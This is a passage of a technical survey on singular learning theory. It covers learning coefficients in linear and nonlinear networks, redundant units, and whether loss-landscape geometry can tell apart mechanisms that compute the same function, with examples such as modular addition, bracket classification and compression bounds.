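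A nonlinear unit makes the difference larger, and λ does depend on whether the unit is in use. Gietelink Oldenziel (2021), in *Singular Information Geometry*, uses the network y = a·tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped function, and notes that its Fisher matrix is degenerate when ab = 0. If the true function is zero, the zero set is the same cross and λ = 1/2. If the true function is α·tanh(βx) with α and β nonzero, the only solutions are (α, β) and (−α, −β). Both are ordinary quadratic minima with λ = 1, because the height and steepness of the curve fix the two weights separately.

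### Linear networks and rank

Replacing the two weights in y = abx with matrices gives the network y = BAx, with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, because the rank of BA, the number of independent directions in its output, cannot exceed H. In 2005 Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out λ and m for every choice of M, H and N and every rank r of the true map.

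For fixed widths, λ depends on the true map only through its rank r. Invertible changes of the input and output coordinates turn any map of rank r into one that copies r coordinates and discards the rest. We can absorb these changes into A and B, and they alter K by at most a constant factor, which does not affect λ.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, give values of λ for networks with three inputs and five outputs. With three hidden units, the network has 24 weights, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 12. The actual values are much lower and rise with the true rank. A general formula in Aoyagi (2025), *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, splits each value into two parts.

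| True rank r | Part in use, r(8 − r)/2 | Idle part | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9/2 | 9/2 |
| 1 | 7/2 | 2 | 11/2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/2 | 13/2 |
| 3 | 15/2 | 0 | 15/2 |

The part in use equals half the dimension of the set of rank-r matrices, so each independent number that specifies the learned map contributes 1/2. The idle part equals the learning coefficient of a smaller network that has r fewer units in every layer and whose true map is zero.

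The rank determines λ, but two ranks can have the same λ. When all three layers have width 2, the formula tabulated in *Learning under Singularity* (Liu and Suzuki, 2024) gives λ = 3/2, 2 and 2 for ranks 0, 1 and 2. Only the multiplicity distinguishes rank 1 (m = 2) from rank 2 (m = 1).

These values are also for the whole zero set, so each is the smallest local coefficient anywhere on it, and individual solutions can have larger ones. For example, the earlier network with three inputs and five outputs can represent the zero map in several ways. If A is zero and the columns of B are independent, K is comparable to the sum of squares of A's nine entries, so λ = 9/2. If B is zero and A is invertible, K is comparable to the sum of squares of B's fifteen entries, so λ = 15/2. The local coefficient of a trained network therefore depends on the ranks of the separate matrices as well as the rank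 of their product.

Aoyagi extended the result in 2024 to linear networks of any depth. The true rank must not exceed the width of the narrowest layer, and *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) points out that this is the condition for the network to be able to represent the true map. If every layer has width 3 and the true map is zero, the formula gives λ = 9/2 for one weight matrix, 7/2 for two and 3 for three or more, even though the number of weights keeps growing. The learned function is the same at every depth, so comparing λ between networks indicates rank only when the architecture is fixed. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks partly because they regard them as the most realistic setting in which theoretical learning coefficients are available.

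### Redundant units

In nonlinear networks the counterpart of rank is the number of hidden units that the learned function requires. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer that compute

f(x) = d + Σ a_i tanh(b_i x + c_i).

A unit in such a network can be redundant in three ways:

- Its outgoing weight a_i is zero, so it has no effect on the output.
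- Its incoming weight b_i is zero, so it outputs a constant, which the output bias d could supply.
- It has the same incoming weight and bias as another unit, or the same with both signs reversed, so one unit could do the work of both.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a smaller network can compute the same function if and only if at least one of these conditions holds. In 2000, Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari described three ways of adding a unit without changing the function, and Farrugia-Roberts matches the conditions to them.

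If no unit is redundant, the only other parameters that give the same function come from reordering the units and reversing their signs. There are finitely many of these, and they are isolated points. A redundant unit produces continuous families instead. For example, drop the biases and suppose that a network with two hidden units has to compute α·tanh(βx), with α and β nonzero. The solutions include three lines:

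- Unit 1 computes the function, a₂ = 0 and b₂ is free.
- Unit 1 computes the function, b₂ = 0 and a₂ is free.
- Both units have incoming weight β, and a₁ + a₂ = α.

The lines a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 0 cross where both weights are zero, as in the two-weight network. The line a₂ = 0 also meets the line of duplicates, at b₂ = β. From there one can gradually move outgoing weight from unit 1 to unit 2 until unit 2 has all of it and unit 1 has no effect. Two solutions that differ only in the order of their units therefore lie on one connected set. Farrugia-Roberts proves that whenever a network has a redundant unit, paths made of straight segments connect all the parameters that compute its function. A path needs at most seven segments if half of the hidden units would be enough to compute the function.

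Parameters with exactly redundant units make up a vanishingly small part of parameter space, so a trained network is more likely to be near such a point than on it. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, defines the "proximate rank" of a parameter as the smallest number of units required by any parameter within a given small distance of it. Bounding it tightly is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases, and even this simple feature can be hard to determine from the weights of a large network. Exact learning coefficients are also scarcer for networks with nonlinear units, but *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives bounds for networks with one hidden layer.

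### Subnetworks and the set of functions

Redundant units also create singular points in the set of functions a network can represent. This was already known for linear networks with a hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output. If the narrowest layer has width d, the network can represent all maps of rank at most d, and the singular points of that set are exactly the maps of rank below d.

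Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, prove a partial extension to fully connected networks with polynomial activation functions. They define a subnetwork as a parameter setting at which some hidden units have zero outgoing weights. Under a condition on the layer widths, the function a subnetwork computes is a singular point of the set of functions the full network can represent.

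The proof uses the fact that, while the redundant unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. Increasing the outgoing weight slightly from zero moves the function in a direction that depends on the incoming weights, so different incoming weights give different directions from the same function. If the polynomial has enough terms, these directions span a space of higher dimension than the set of functions itself, which can't happen at a smooth point.

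To have "enough terms", the polynomial must have more nonzero coefficients than the set of functions has dimensions. For generic polynomials of high degree, that dimension equals the number of weights except in some very narrow architectures, so a network with a million weights would need an activation with more than a million terms. Shahverdi and colleagues sketch how approximation might extend the result to other smooth activations, but do not prove it. They also leave open whether every singular point of these sets comes from a subnetwork.

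A singular point of this kind belongs to the set of representable functions, which depends only on the architecture. The loss is a function of the weights and also depends on the data. Shahverdi and colleagues call their notion and that of singular learning theory "different and incomparable", and each can occur without the other. For instance, the model y = abx has a smooth set of representable functions, but all the minima of its loss are degenerate.

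Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at many positions in the input, are the opposite case. *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks* (2024) found that the singular points of their function sets can come only from subnetworks, and Shahverdi and colleagues extended this to more general polynomials. Apart from the zero function, these are points where the set crosses itself. Only finitely many weight settings give each such function, and at each of them any small change in the weights changes the function to first order. If the true function lies at a crossing and there is enough data to tell the representable functions apart, each solution is an ordinary quadratic minimum with λ = d/2, where d is the number of weights, so the crossing cannot be detected from the loss near any one solution.

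If a hidden unit in a fully connected network has zero incoming and outgoing weights, and the activation function is zero at zero, then the gradient with respect to all of that unit's weights is zero. Any point where the loss of the smaller network, without that unit, has zero gradient is therefore also a zero-gradient point for the full network. Shahverdi and colleagues show that such points occur for a substantial range of target functions, and offer this as a geometric explanation of why training tends to leave some units unused. The explanation is incomplete because they do not determine whether these points are minima or saddle points, which gradient descent could escape.

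### Where gradient flow can go in ReLU networks

In *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) study another set, which confines a ReLU network's weights during gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For each hidden unit, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant. If a unit has one incoming weight b and one outgoing weight a, these weights therefore stay on the curve b² − a² = c, where the initial weights determine c.

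If c is not zero, the curve is a hyperbola with two separate branches, and training cannot pass between them. If c is zero, the curve is a pair of diagonals that cross at a singular point, where both weights are zero and the unit is cut off from the network. A random start almost never gives c = 0. Nurisso and colleagues prove more generally that, for networks whose connections form any graph without loops, the singular points of the confining set correspond to disconnected subnetworks, and that gradient flow from a generic start cannot reach them.

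This limits what the Bayesian results imply about training. When the true function is zero, the posterior gives extra weight to the centre of the cross ab = 0, but gradient flow with c > 0 can reach the cross only at a = 0, b = ±√c. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights breaks the conservation law. In experiments by Nurisso and colleagues, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights brought networks close to disconnected configurations.

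### Size and algorithm

One can object that all these theorems match singularities to the size of a computation but don't identify which computation it is. Suppose one linear network learns to copy its first two inputs and another its last two. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, relabelling them turns one loss into the other exactly, so corresponding solutions have identical germs up to that relabelling. The geometry determines that the rank is two but not which rank-two map the network has learned. Rank is also a property of the function, so it can't distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) similarly describes degeneracy as reflecting how much of a network's capacity the task uses and which directions the learned function ignores.

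The geometry also depends on which inputs activate each hidden unit. Aoyagi's result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer sorts the hidden units into groups, treats each group as a linear network and adds up their coefficients. For example, a network with one input, two outputs and two hidden units with biases has eight weights. We can assume that the inputs lie between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, so that no input is near the point where a unit switches on. If both units are active only on the positive inputs and the task there needs both, the weights can change in four independent ways without changing the outputs. That leaves four constrained directions, so λ = 4/2 = 2. If one unit handles the positive inputs and the other the negative ones, each unit can only rescale its own weights. That leaves six constrained directions, so λ = 6/2 = 3, even though both tasks need two units.

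The two ReLU networks compute different functions, but in the tanh network with two hidden units, λ differs even between solutions that compute the same function. At a typical solution where unit 2 has no outgoing weight, K rises quadratically in three of the four directions, so λ = 3/2. When the units are duplicates that both contribute to the output, one can become slightly steeper and the other slightly shallower so that their first-order effects cancel. K then rises only as the fourth power of their difference in steepness, so that direction contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2, giving λ = 5/4.

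The same thing happens when a mixture of two bell curves, each with variance one, is fitted to data from a single such curve. The local coefficient is 1 at a typical solution where one curve has zero weight, and 3/4 where the two curves coincide. Drton and Plummer checked the smaller value by simulation, with samples of 50 to 100 observations. Theory predicted that twice the log marginal likelihood, measured relative to the true distribution, would fall by 1.5 for each unit increase in the log of the sample size. They measured a fall of 1.62, while counting parameters would have predicted 3.

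So the objection is too strong if "size" means only rank or the number of required units. The reply is also limited, because the duplicate and the silent unit differ only in how a network carries a unit it does not need. Someone who regards them as the same algorithm would take the two coefficients as evidence that one algorithm can have two germs. A more convincing case for the correspondence would compare two networks that compute the same function by different procedures, with no spare units in either.

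## Whether loss geometry can distinguish mechanisms that compute the same function

A network's loss depends on its weights only through its outputs, so two networks that compute the same function have the same loss on every dataset, however differently they work inside. This seems to imply that the geometry of the loss cannot be used to distinguish them either, and that a singularity could reveal at most which function a network computes.

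The last step is wrong because the germ at a parameter includes the loss at nearby parameters, and two parameters that compute the same function can have neighbours that compute different functions.

### A counterexample with two weights

Consider the model y = a²bx with true slope 0, so that K = a⁴b². The parameters (a, b) = (0, 1) and (1, 0) both compute the zero function. Near (0, 1), b is close to 1 and K behaves like a⁴, so λ = 1/4. Near (1, 0), a is close to 1 and K behaves like b², so λ = 1/2. Increasing a by 0.1 from (0, 1) gives a slope of 0.01 and an excess loss of 0.0001. Increasing b by 0.1 from (1, 0) gives a slope of 0.1 and an excess loss of 0.01, a hundred times as much.

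The chain rule shows where the argument fails in general. At a solution that reproduces the truth exactly, the Hessian of K is JᵀFJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and F measures how quickly the loss grows as the outputs move away from the correct ones. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) uses this classical formula to compare mechanisms. Two solutions that compute the same function have the same F but can have different J. In the example, both derivatives of the slope a²b are zero at (0, 1), while at (1, 0) its derivative with respect to b is 1.

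The argument does hold when a symmetry of the architecture, such as reordering the hidden units, maps one solution to the other. Each neighbour of one solution then computes the same function as the corresponding neighbour of the other, so the two germs are identical.

The difference between the germs also affects the Bayesian posterior, where the odds of the region around (0, 1) over the region around (1, 0) grow like n^(1/4). *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) contains a theorem that the posterior odds between best-fitting parameters change at polynomial rates only through differences in their local learning coefficients, λ. A geometric difference that leaves λ unchanged, such as a different multiplicity, can therefore change the odds only by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n.

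The example refutes the argument, but it is weak evidence that differences in geometry correspond to differences in algorithm. Both parameters multiply the input by zero, just at different steps, and few people would call that two algorithms.

### A shared value and a lookup table

A slightly larger model can hold two recognisably different procedures. Suppose the input is a label i from 1 to 10, the correct output is always 1, and the model outputs

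gc + hd_i.

Here c is one value shared by all the labels, d₁ to d₁₀ are the entries of a lookup table, and g and h are gates that scale the shared value and the table entries, respectively. With g = c = 1 and h = 0, the model gives the shared value for every label. With g = c = 0, h = 1 and every d_i = 1, it looks up each label's answer separately. Both solutions give the same output on every possible input.

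At the lookup solution, changing a table entry affects only its own output, so there are ten well-determined directions and λ = 5. At the shared solution, the closed gate keeps the table from affecting the outputs, and only two kinds of small change matter. Changing the product gc shifts all ten outputs together, while opening the gate h lets the table's leftover values affect them. If those values are unequal, the two changes are independent and λ = 1. The posterior odds in favour of the shared solution then grow like n⁴.

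Without the gates, the model outputs c + d_i. It can still use either procedure, with c = 1 and an empty table, or c = 0 and every entry equal to 1. But K depends only on the ten sums c + d_i, so shifting the parameters turns one germ exactly into the other. Both solutions have λ = 5, and even labelling the weights does not distinguish them. So a difference in mechanism need not change the germ, even when the function, data and architecture are all the same.

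If the ungated model counts as always running the same procedure, adding c to d_i, with only the constants differing, then by that standard the gated model also runs only one procedure. Someone who accepts this argument for the ungated model but not for the gated model needs a reason to treat them differently.

Lžičař's main example also compares two implementations of the same function. The task is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by p, as a clock does with p = 12. A lookup implementation stores a separate list of p scores for each of the p² pairs of inputs. A shared implementation stores one list and reads it at a position that depends on the sum. Adding a constant to every score in a list does not change the predicted probabilities, so only p − 1 directions per list affect the predictions. This gives λ = p²(p − 1)/2 for the lookup implementation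 and (p − 1)/2 for the shared one. For p = 5, the values are 50 and 2, although the predictions are identical.

These values describe two families of perturbations that Lžičař chose in advance, not what a network learned. In one family each list can vary separately, and in the other all the pairs must share a list. Lžičař also trained ordinary fully connected networks on the task for p = 5, 7 and 11 and counted the independent ways in which small weight changes could alter the predictions. The counts were 100, 294 and 1,210, exactly the lookup values of p²(p − 1). Networks built to share a single list gave 4, 6 and 10. However, for p = 5 and 7, the counts were the same at random initialisation, before any training.

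If small weight changes can move every output independently, then in suitable coordinates K is a sum of squares with one term per output. The learning coefficient λ is then half the number of outputs, whatever mechanism the network uses. This can easily happen when a wide network learns a small task, as with the ungated table. It cannot happen when the network has fewer weights than outputs, so the learning coefficient is more likely to reflect the mechanism when the data are rich relative to the network.

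### Small differences in curvature

Inferring a difference in mechanism from a difference in geometry is also unsafe. The parameters (0, 1) and (1, 0) show this for anyone who regards them as one algorithm, as do the silent and duplicate hidden units with coefficients of 3/2 and 5/4. Also, λ can jump when a network changes by an arbitrarily small amount.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the jump in the learning coefficient λ with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is a small constant. If c is exactly zero, λ = 1/4. For any other value, the quadratic term dominates close enough to the minimum, and λ = 1/2. Two networks with c = 0 and c = 0.001 would therefore have different learning coefficients, even though they would be almost indistinguishable in practice.

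Their remedy is to measure the exponent at a chosen tolerance instead of taking the tolerance to zero:

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε.

The two terms of the loss are equal at w = c, so the value changes from about 1/4 to about 1/2 as ε falls past c⁴. With c = 0.001, the change occurs near ε = 10⁻¹², far below any loss difference an experimenter could measure. A finite tolerance can also help when a mechanism can't be seen from the exact coefficient. If a network almost shares a rule across inputs, the directions that break the sharing have little curvature, so they add little to the coefficient at a coarse tolerance. Lžičař proves a bound of this kind on the leftover curvature, but warns that small leftover curvature does not by itself show that the network uses the proposed rule.

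The drawback is that the answer now depends on ε. Bushnaq and colleagues don't prescribe a value but suggest choosing one to suit the question, for instance based on the variation between networks trained from different random starts.

### Different functions with the same loss

So far the model has been able to reproduce the truth exactly, so zero excess loss determines its outputs on the data. When the model cannot do this, different functions can have the same training loss.

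Suppose a model with one weight θ outputs cos θ on one input and sin θ on another, and the correct output is 0 on both. The mean squared error is (cos²θ + sin²θ)/2 = 1/2 for every θ. The excess loss is therefore zero everywhere, and the learning coefficient λ is 0, just as it would be if the weight had no effect on the outputs. But changing the weight does change both outputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this by comparing the network with itself instead of with the correct answers. For a network with weights θ*, they define the behavioural loss of other weights θ as

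L_B(θ|θ*) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the training inputs. In the example this equals 1 − cos(θ − θ*), which is close to ½(θ − θ*)² for small changes, so the behavioural coefficient λ_B is 1/2 and correctly records one effective weight. The definition also works for a network that has not finished training, because θ* always minimises its own behavioural loss.

The coefficient λ_B of the behavioural loss, which measures changes in a network's outputs, can be smaller than the coefficient λ of the training loss. Suppose a model outputs w² and the correct output is −1, so its best weight under squared error is w = 0. The excess training loss there is 2w² + w⁴, with λ = 1/2, but the behavioural loss is w⁴, with λ_B = 1/4. The claim that λ_B is always at least λ rests on the fact that reproducing a network's outputs is a stricter demand than matching its average loss.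 That fact concerns only where the two losses are zero, not how fast they rise from there, so the inequality needs extra assumptions. The two losses coincide when the model fits the correct outputs exactly and the training loss is squared error.

If two networks compute the same function, they have the same behavioural loss on parameter space, but its germs at their two parameter points can still differ. In the model y = a²bx, the local learning coefficients are still 1/4 and 1/2. The behavioural loss therefore prevents confusion between different functions while preserving information about how each network computes its own.

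### Networks that agree only on the training data

The behavioural loss uses the training inputs, so it can still fail to distinguish networks that differ on other inputs. For example, it separates the earlier squaring and absolute-value solutions only if the sum includes an input on which they disagree, such as 2. An investigator who cares about behaviour in new circumstances therefore has to choose inputs from those circumstances, which requires some idea of where the networks might disagree.

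In other cases, two solutions agree on the training data but the loss has different local geometry around each. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) studies small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that classify strings of brackets. One solution, Nested, checks that the brackets pair off properly. Another, Equal-Count, checks only that there are as many opening as closing brackets, so it accepts "())(". Both classify the training data perfectly. Wang and Murfet estimated how strongly each training string affected each solution's learning coefficient. The estimates for the two solutions differed most on strings that were almost nested or almost equal in count. When they changed how often such strings appeared and retrained, the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm shifted.

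This is some of the best evidence that local geometry on the training data carries information about which algorithm a network has learned. However, the two solutions disagree on other strings, so they do not compute the same function. The evidence also depends on gradient descent favouring the solutions that the posterior favours, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis supported by some evidence. Changing input frequencies does not alter the exact λ of a perfect fit, so the reweighting presumably acts on the geometry at the finite scale that the estimator measures, or through the small errors that remain after training.

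In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied the paths between solutions instead of the germs at them. They call two networks mechanistically similar if both are unaffected by the same changes to the input. To make dissimilar networks, they added a small box, whose position indicated the class, to the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes. A network trained with the boxes relied on them, while one trained without them used the picture and ignored the boxes.

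They show that, given enough spare parameters, a continuous path of low loss joins even dissimilar solutions, so the low-loss parameters need not split into a separate piece for each mechanism. In experiments with ResNet-18 and VGG-13, two image-classification networks, they found simple curved paths between dissimilar solutions but no straight ones, even after reordering the units to align the networks. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two solutions, after allowing for symmetries, then the mechanisms differ. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. The converse is false, because in a linear model y = Wx, a straight line of solutions joins any two solutions, even if they use different features.

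Lubana and colleagues also used the pattern to design a way of retraining networks. They took networks trained on data in which 60% of the images had boxes and retrained them on 2,500 images without boxes. One method was ordinary fine-tuning. Another added two terms, one that pushed the network across a loss barrier from its starting point and one that matched its average internal representations of boxed and unboxed images.

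| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | With barrier and matching terms |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, picture replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still followed the box. With the added terms, it used the picture instead, and its accuracy fell to about 10%, the chance level, when only the box was informative. Both terms were important, so the barrier alone does not explain the change.

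This supports the heuristic reading of the correspondence, but the existence of a straight low-loss path is not an invariant of a singularity. It depends on which two solutions are compared and on the coordinates, since a nonlinear change of coordinates bends straight lines. It also does not directly address whether loss geometry can distinguish mechanisms that compute the same function, because networks that respond differently to altered images compute different functions.

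### Clock and pizza

The best-known case of two mechanisms for one task is addition modulo 59. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes. When it is constant, the network can only add the two inputs' representations before its later layers.

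In the networks they focused on, the numbers lie around a circle, with the number a at an angle wa. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points to obtain the angle w(a + b), using the trigonometric addition formulas, and then finds the answer c whose angle matches. The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

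so it lies on a line through the centre at half the required angle. Absolute values, which ReLU units can supply, then double the angle and remove the ambiguity about which side of the centre the midpoint is on. The method struggles when the points are nearly opposite, because the midpoint is then close to the centre whatever the sum is.

The scores that the algorithms give a candidate answer c reflect this weakness:

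- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, as one would expect if some circles work well on inputs where others work poorly. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three. The similarity between a score's responses to changes in each of the two inputs was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention.

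When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, the learned algorithm changed sharply from pizza to clock, at a point that depended on the width of the network. Networks also learn algorithms other than these two, since only about 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy arranged the numbers in circles at all.

Clock and pizza are an imperfect test of the learning coefficient λ because they compute the same function only in a loose sense. They choose the same answer for every pair of inputs, but their scores, and hence their probabilities, differ by the factor that depends on a − b. They are therefore different functions under a loss based on probabilities. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by this output pattern, not by the circuit that produces it, so training the two networks to give identical scores would remove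 the evidence that one of them uses the pizza algorithm. The networks also differ in attention strength, which gives them different parameter-function maps, so a difference in λ could come from the architecture.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that there are two mechanisms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number by combining partial information from several cycles. They acknowledge low-level differences between the two.

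Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the clock does not arise naturally. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the signals reaching each group in the first layer after attention. In both kinds of network, including two that Zhong and colleagues had released, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, rather than the circle that the clock algorithm predicts.

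They then compared hundreds of networks by where each neuron responded most strongly, using a standard distance between distributions. The two kinds of attention network were about 0.03 apart, while each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from a network that receives the two numbers side by side. But the two attention types were 0.775 apart on Zhong and colleagues' measure of response symmetry, which is hard to reconcile with calling them nearly the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that ordinary attention acts as a weak nonlinearity and gives some neurons an extra component that depends on a + b.

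Both sides can be right about their own level of description. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat representations as equivalent in kind if one is a linear projection of the other, a criterion that covers even the network that reads the numbers side by side. Zhong and colleagues compare operations and output patterns. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues add a finer level. They point out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by listing the later layers' outputs for every input, which leaves open how those layers double the angle. A difference in λ between the two kinds of network would not settle which level is right.

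### Several explanations of one network

The same problem arises outside modular addition. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into readable algorithms, pick out a single explanation. They trained networks on Boolean functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

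The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its outputs on their own. Many circuits did so without error, and the neurons in a single circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in several consistent ways. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that could represent its variables. They counted a match as perfect if swapping values inside the network always had the same effect as swapping them in the algorithm. Two different algorithms for XOR matched perfectly, each in several places in the network.

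A network at a given setting of its weights has only one germ of the loss. If the network runs two incompatible algorithms by the accepted standard, no feature of the germ can determine which one it runs, because by that standard it runs both. A defender of the correspondence has to hold that the standard is too permissive and that a better one would leave only one algorithm. The geometry of the loss might then help to choose between the two, since it depends on which small changes to the weights affect the outputs.

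Lžičař tried something similar on transformers whose mechanism is known because a compiler, Tracr, produced their weights from short programs. Two programs implement the rule "the previous symbol is a and the current one is b" differently but give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of up to four symbols. For each of four intermediate steps, Lžičař switched off the pair of internal directions that the compiler had used, then tested how well different pairs accounted for the resulting change in the outputs on strings held out from the fitting. The compiler's pair left essentially no error. The other named pairs left a relative error of at least 0.67, and the best of 500 random pairs left between 0.009 and 0.058.

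So an investigator can use local geometry to reject wrong hypotheses about where a computation happens, at least when they already know the right response to look for. But the test was fragile. At the final output of each program, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's, and allowing the two directions in a pair to mix freely removed the compiler's advantage in three of the four intermediate steps. Lžičař does not claim that the method can find a network's mechanism from its predictions.

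No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to take trained networks with matching outputs, establish by other means that their mechanisms differ, and compare their learning coefficients. Compiled programs could supply networks whose mechanisms are known. A fair comparison would implement both mechanisms in the same architecture, match their output probabilities as well as their chosen answers, and use a task with too many outputs for the weights to change each one independently.

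## What the learning coefficient alone can say about structure

Nobody can write out the germ of the loss for a large network, so researchers usually estimate a single number instead, the learning coefficient λ. This number leaves out most of the local geometry, as an example with only two weights can show.

### Three minima with the same coefficient

The functions x², x²y² and x⁴ + y⁴ all have λ = 1/2 at the origin. The table describes the region of the square |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1 where each function is below ε = 0.0001.

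| Excess loss | Zero set | Region below 0.0001 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | a line | a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long | 0.040 |
| x²y² | two crossing lines | a cross, thickest at the centre | 0.224 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | a single point | a rounded square 0.2 across | 0.037 |

The areas of the strip and the rounded square both shrink in proportion to √ε, so they differ by about 7% at every small tolerance. The cross has a larger area because of a logarithmic factor, which is reflected in the multiplicity but not in λ.

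In a small model, λ = 1/2 can mean that one weight affects the output and the other doesn't. It can also mean that two weights act in a chain, as in y = abx with true slope 0, or that they act separately and weakly, as when a model outputs a² on one input and b² on another and both correct outputs are zero. Larger models allow many more combinations. For example, λ = 4 could come from eight directions in which the loss rises quadratically, or from sixteen in which it rises as the fourth power.

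Unequal coefficients are more informative than equal ones. Lau and colleagues proved that a smooth change of coordinates preserves λ, so two germs with different coefficients can't be equivalent. But inequivalent germs can still correspond to the same algorithm, as in the tanh network with a silent or a duplicate unit.

### The cost of refinement

The learning coefficient λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify an almost correct parameter precisely enough to halve its already small excess loss.

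A minimum with a lower learning coefficient can have a smaller region of acceptable values at a given loss tolerance ε. For example, x² has coefficient 1/2 and 10⁸x⁴ has coefficient 1/4, but at ε = 0.0001 the interval of acceptable values is 0.02 long for x² and only 0.002 long for 10⁸x⁴. Dividing ε by 16 leaves a quarter of the first interval and half of the second, and the two become equal at ε = 10⁻⁸. The minimum with the lower coefficient has more volume only below that tolerance. In Bayesian learning with n examples, the relevant tolerance is about 1/n, so the two volumes become equal at roughly 100 million examples.

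### Description length

A cost in bits suggests a connection with the principle of minimum description length, which judges a model by how short a message it allows one to write about the data. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove such a connection. Suppose a sender and a receiver both know a network's architecture. The sender first describes one of the distributions that the network can represent, and then sends the data in a code based on it, which spends −log p(x) on each observation x. The redundancy R_n is how much longer this two-part message is than one that uses the true distribution for free. If the network can represent the true distribution, there is a two-part code for which

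R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded in probability.

These are the same complexity terms as in the free energy formula. To construct the code, the two parties agree on a finite list of distributions such that every distribution the network can represent is within ε of one on the list. The description of a listed distribution has length log(Vol(W)/V(ε)), where Vol(W) is the volume of the whole parameter space and V(ε) is the volume of the parameters within ε of that distribution. Distributions that take up more of parameter space therefore get shorter descriptions. Reducing ε lengthens the first part of the message and shortens the second. The best ε is of order 1/n, because n examples are not enough to locate the true distribution more precisely than that. With this ε, the volume law gives the λ log n term.

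The linear network with three inputs, three hidden units and five outputs shows the saving. If each of its 24 weights counted in full, the leading term would be 12 log₂ n, or about 239 bits for a million examples. With its actual coefficients, the leading term is about 90 bits when the true map is zero and 150 when the map has rank 3. (The theorem as stated covers only finitely many possible observations, but Urdshals and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to the continuous case.)

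The message describes a distribution but not how to compute it. V(ε) includes every parameter that gives nearly the right outputs, whatever mechanism it uses. The gated model could share one value or use a lookup table. Both kinds of solution add to the volume, and the smallest coefficient determines the leading term. The theorem therefore gives the message length needed to describe a function with a given architecture, but it does not distinguish between the algorithms that compute that function.

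Urdshals and colleagues also give a less formal argument about individual solutions. Quantisation means rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values, so that it takes fewer bits to store. If a grid cell must have no more volume than the region with excess loss below ε, a network with d weights needs about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

Equal volume does not guarantee that the cell fits inside the region. At ε = 0.0001, the formula gives a grid spacing of 0.1 for all three minima. A square cell of that size, centred on the minimum, fits inside the cross and the rounded square but not inside the strip, which is 0.02 wide. In the limit of small ε, a uniform grid needs twice as many bits per weight for x² as for x⁴ + y⁴, because it gives y as many bits as x even though y does not affect x². So even compressibility depends on more than λ, unless the compression method can give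 each weight its own precision.

### Compression experiments

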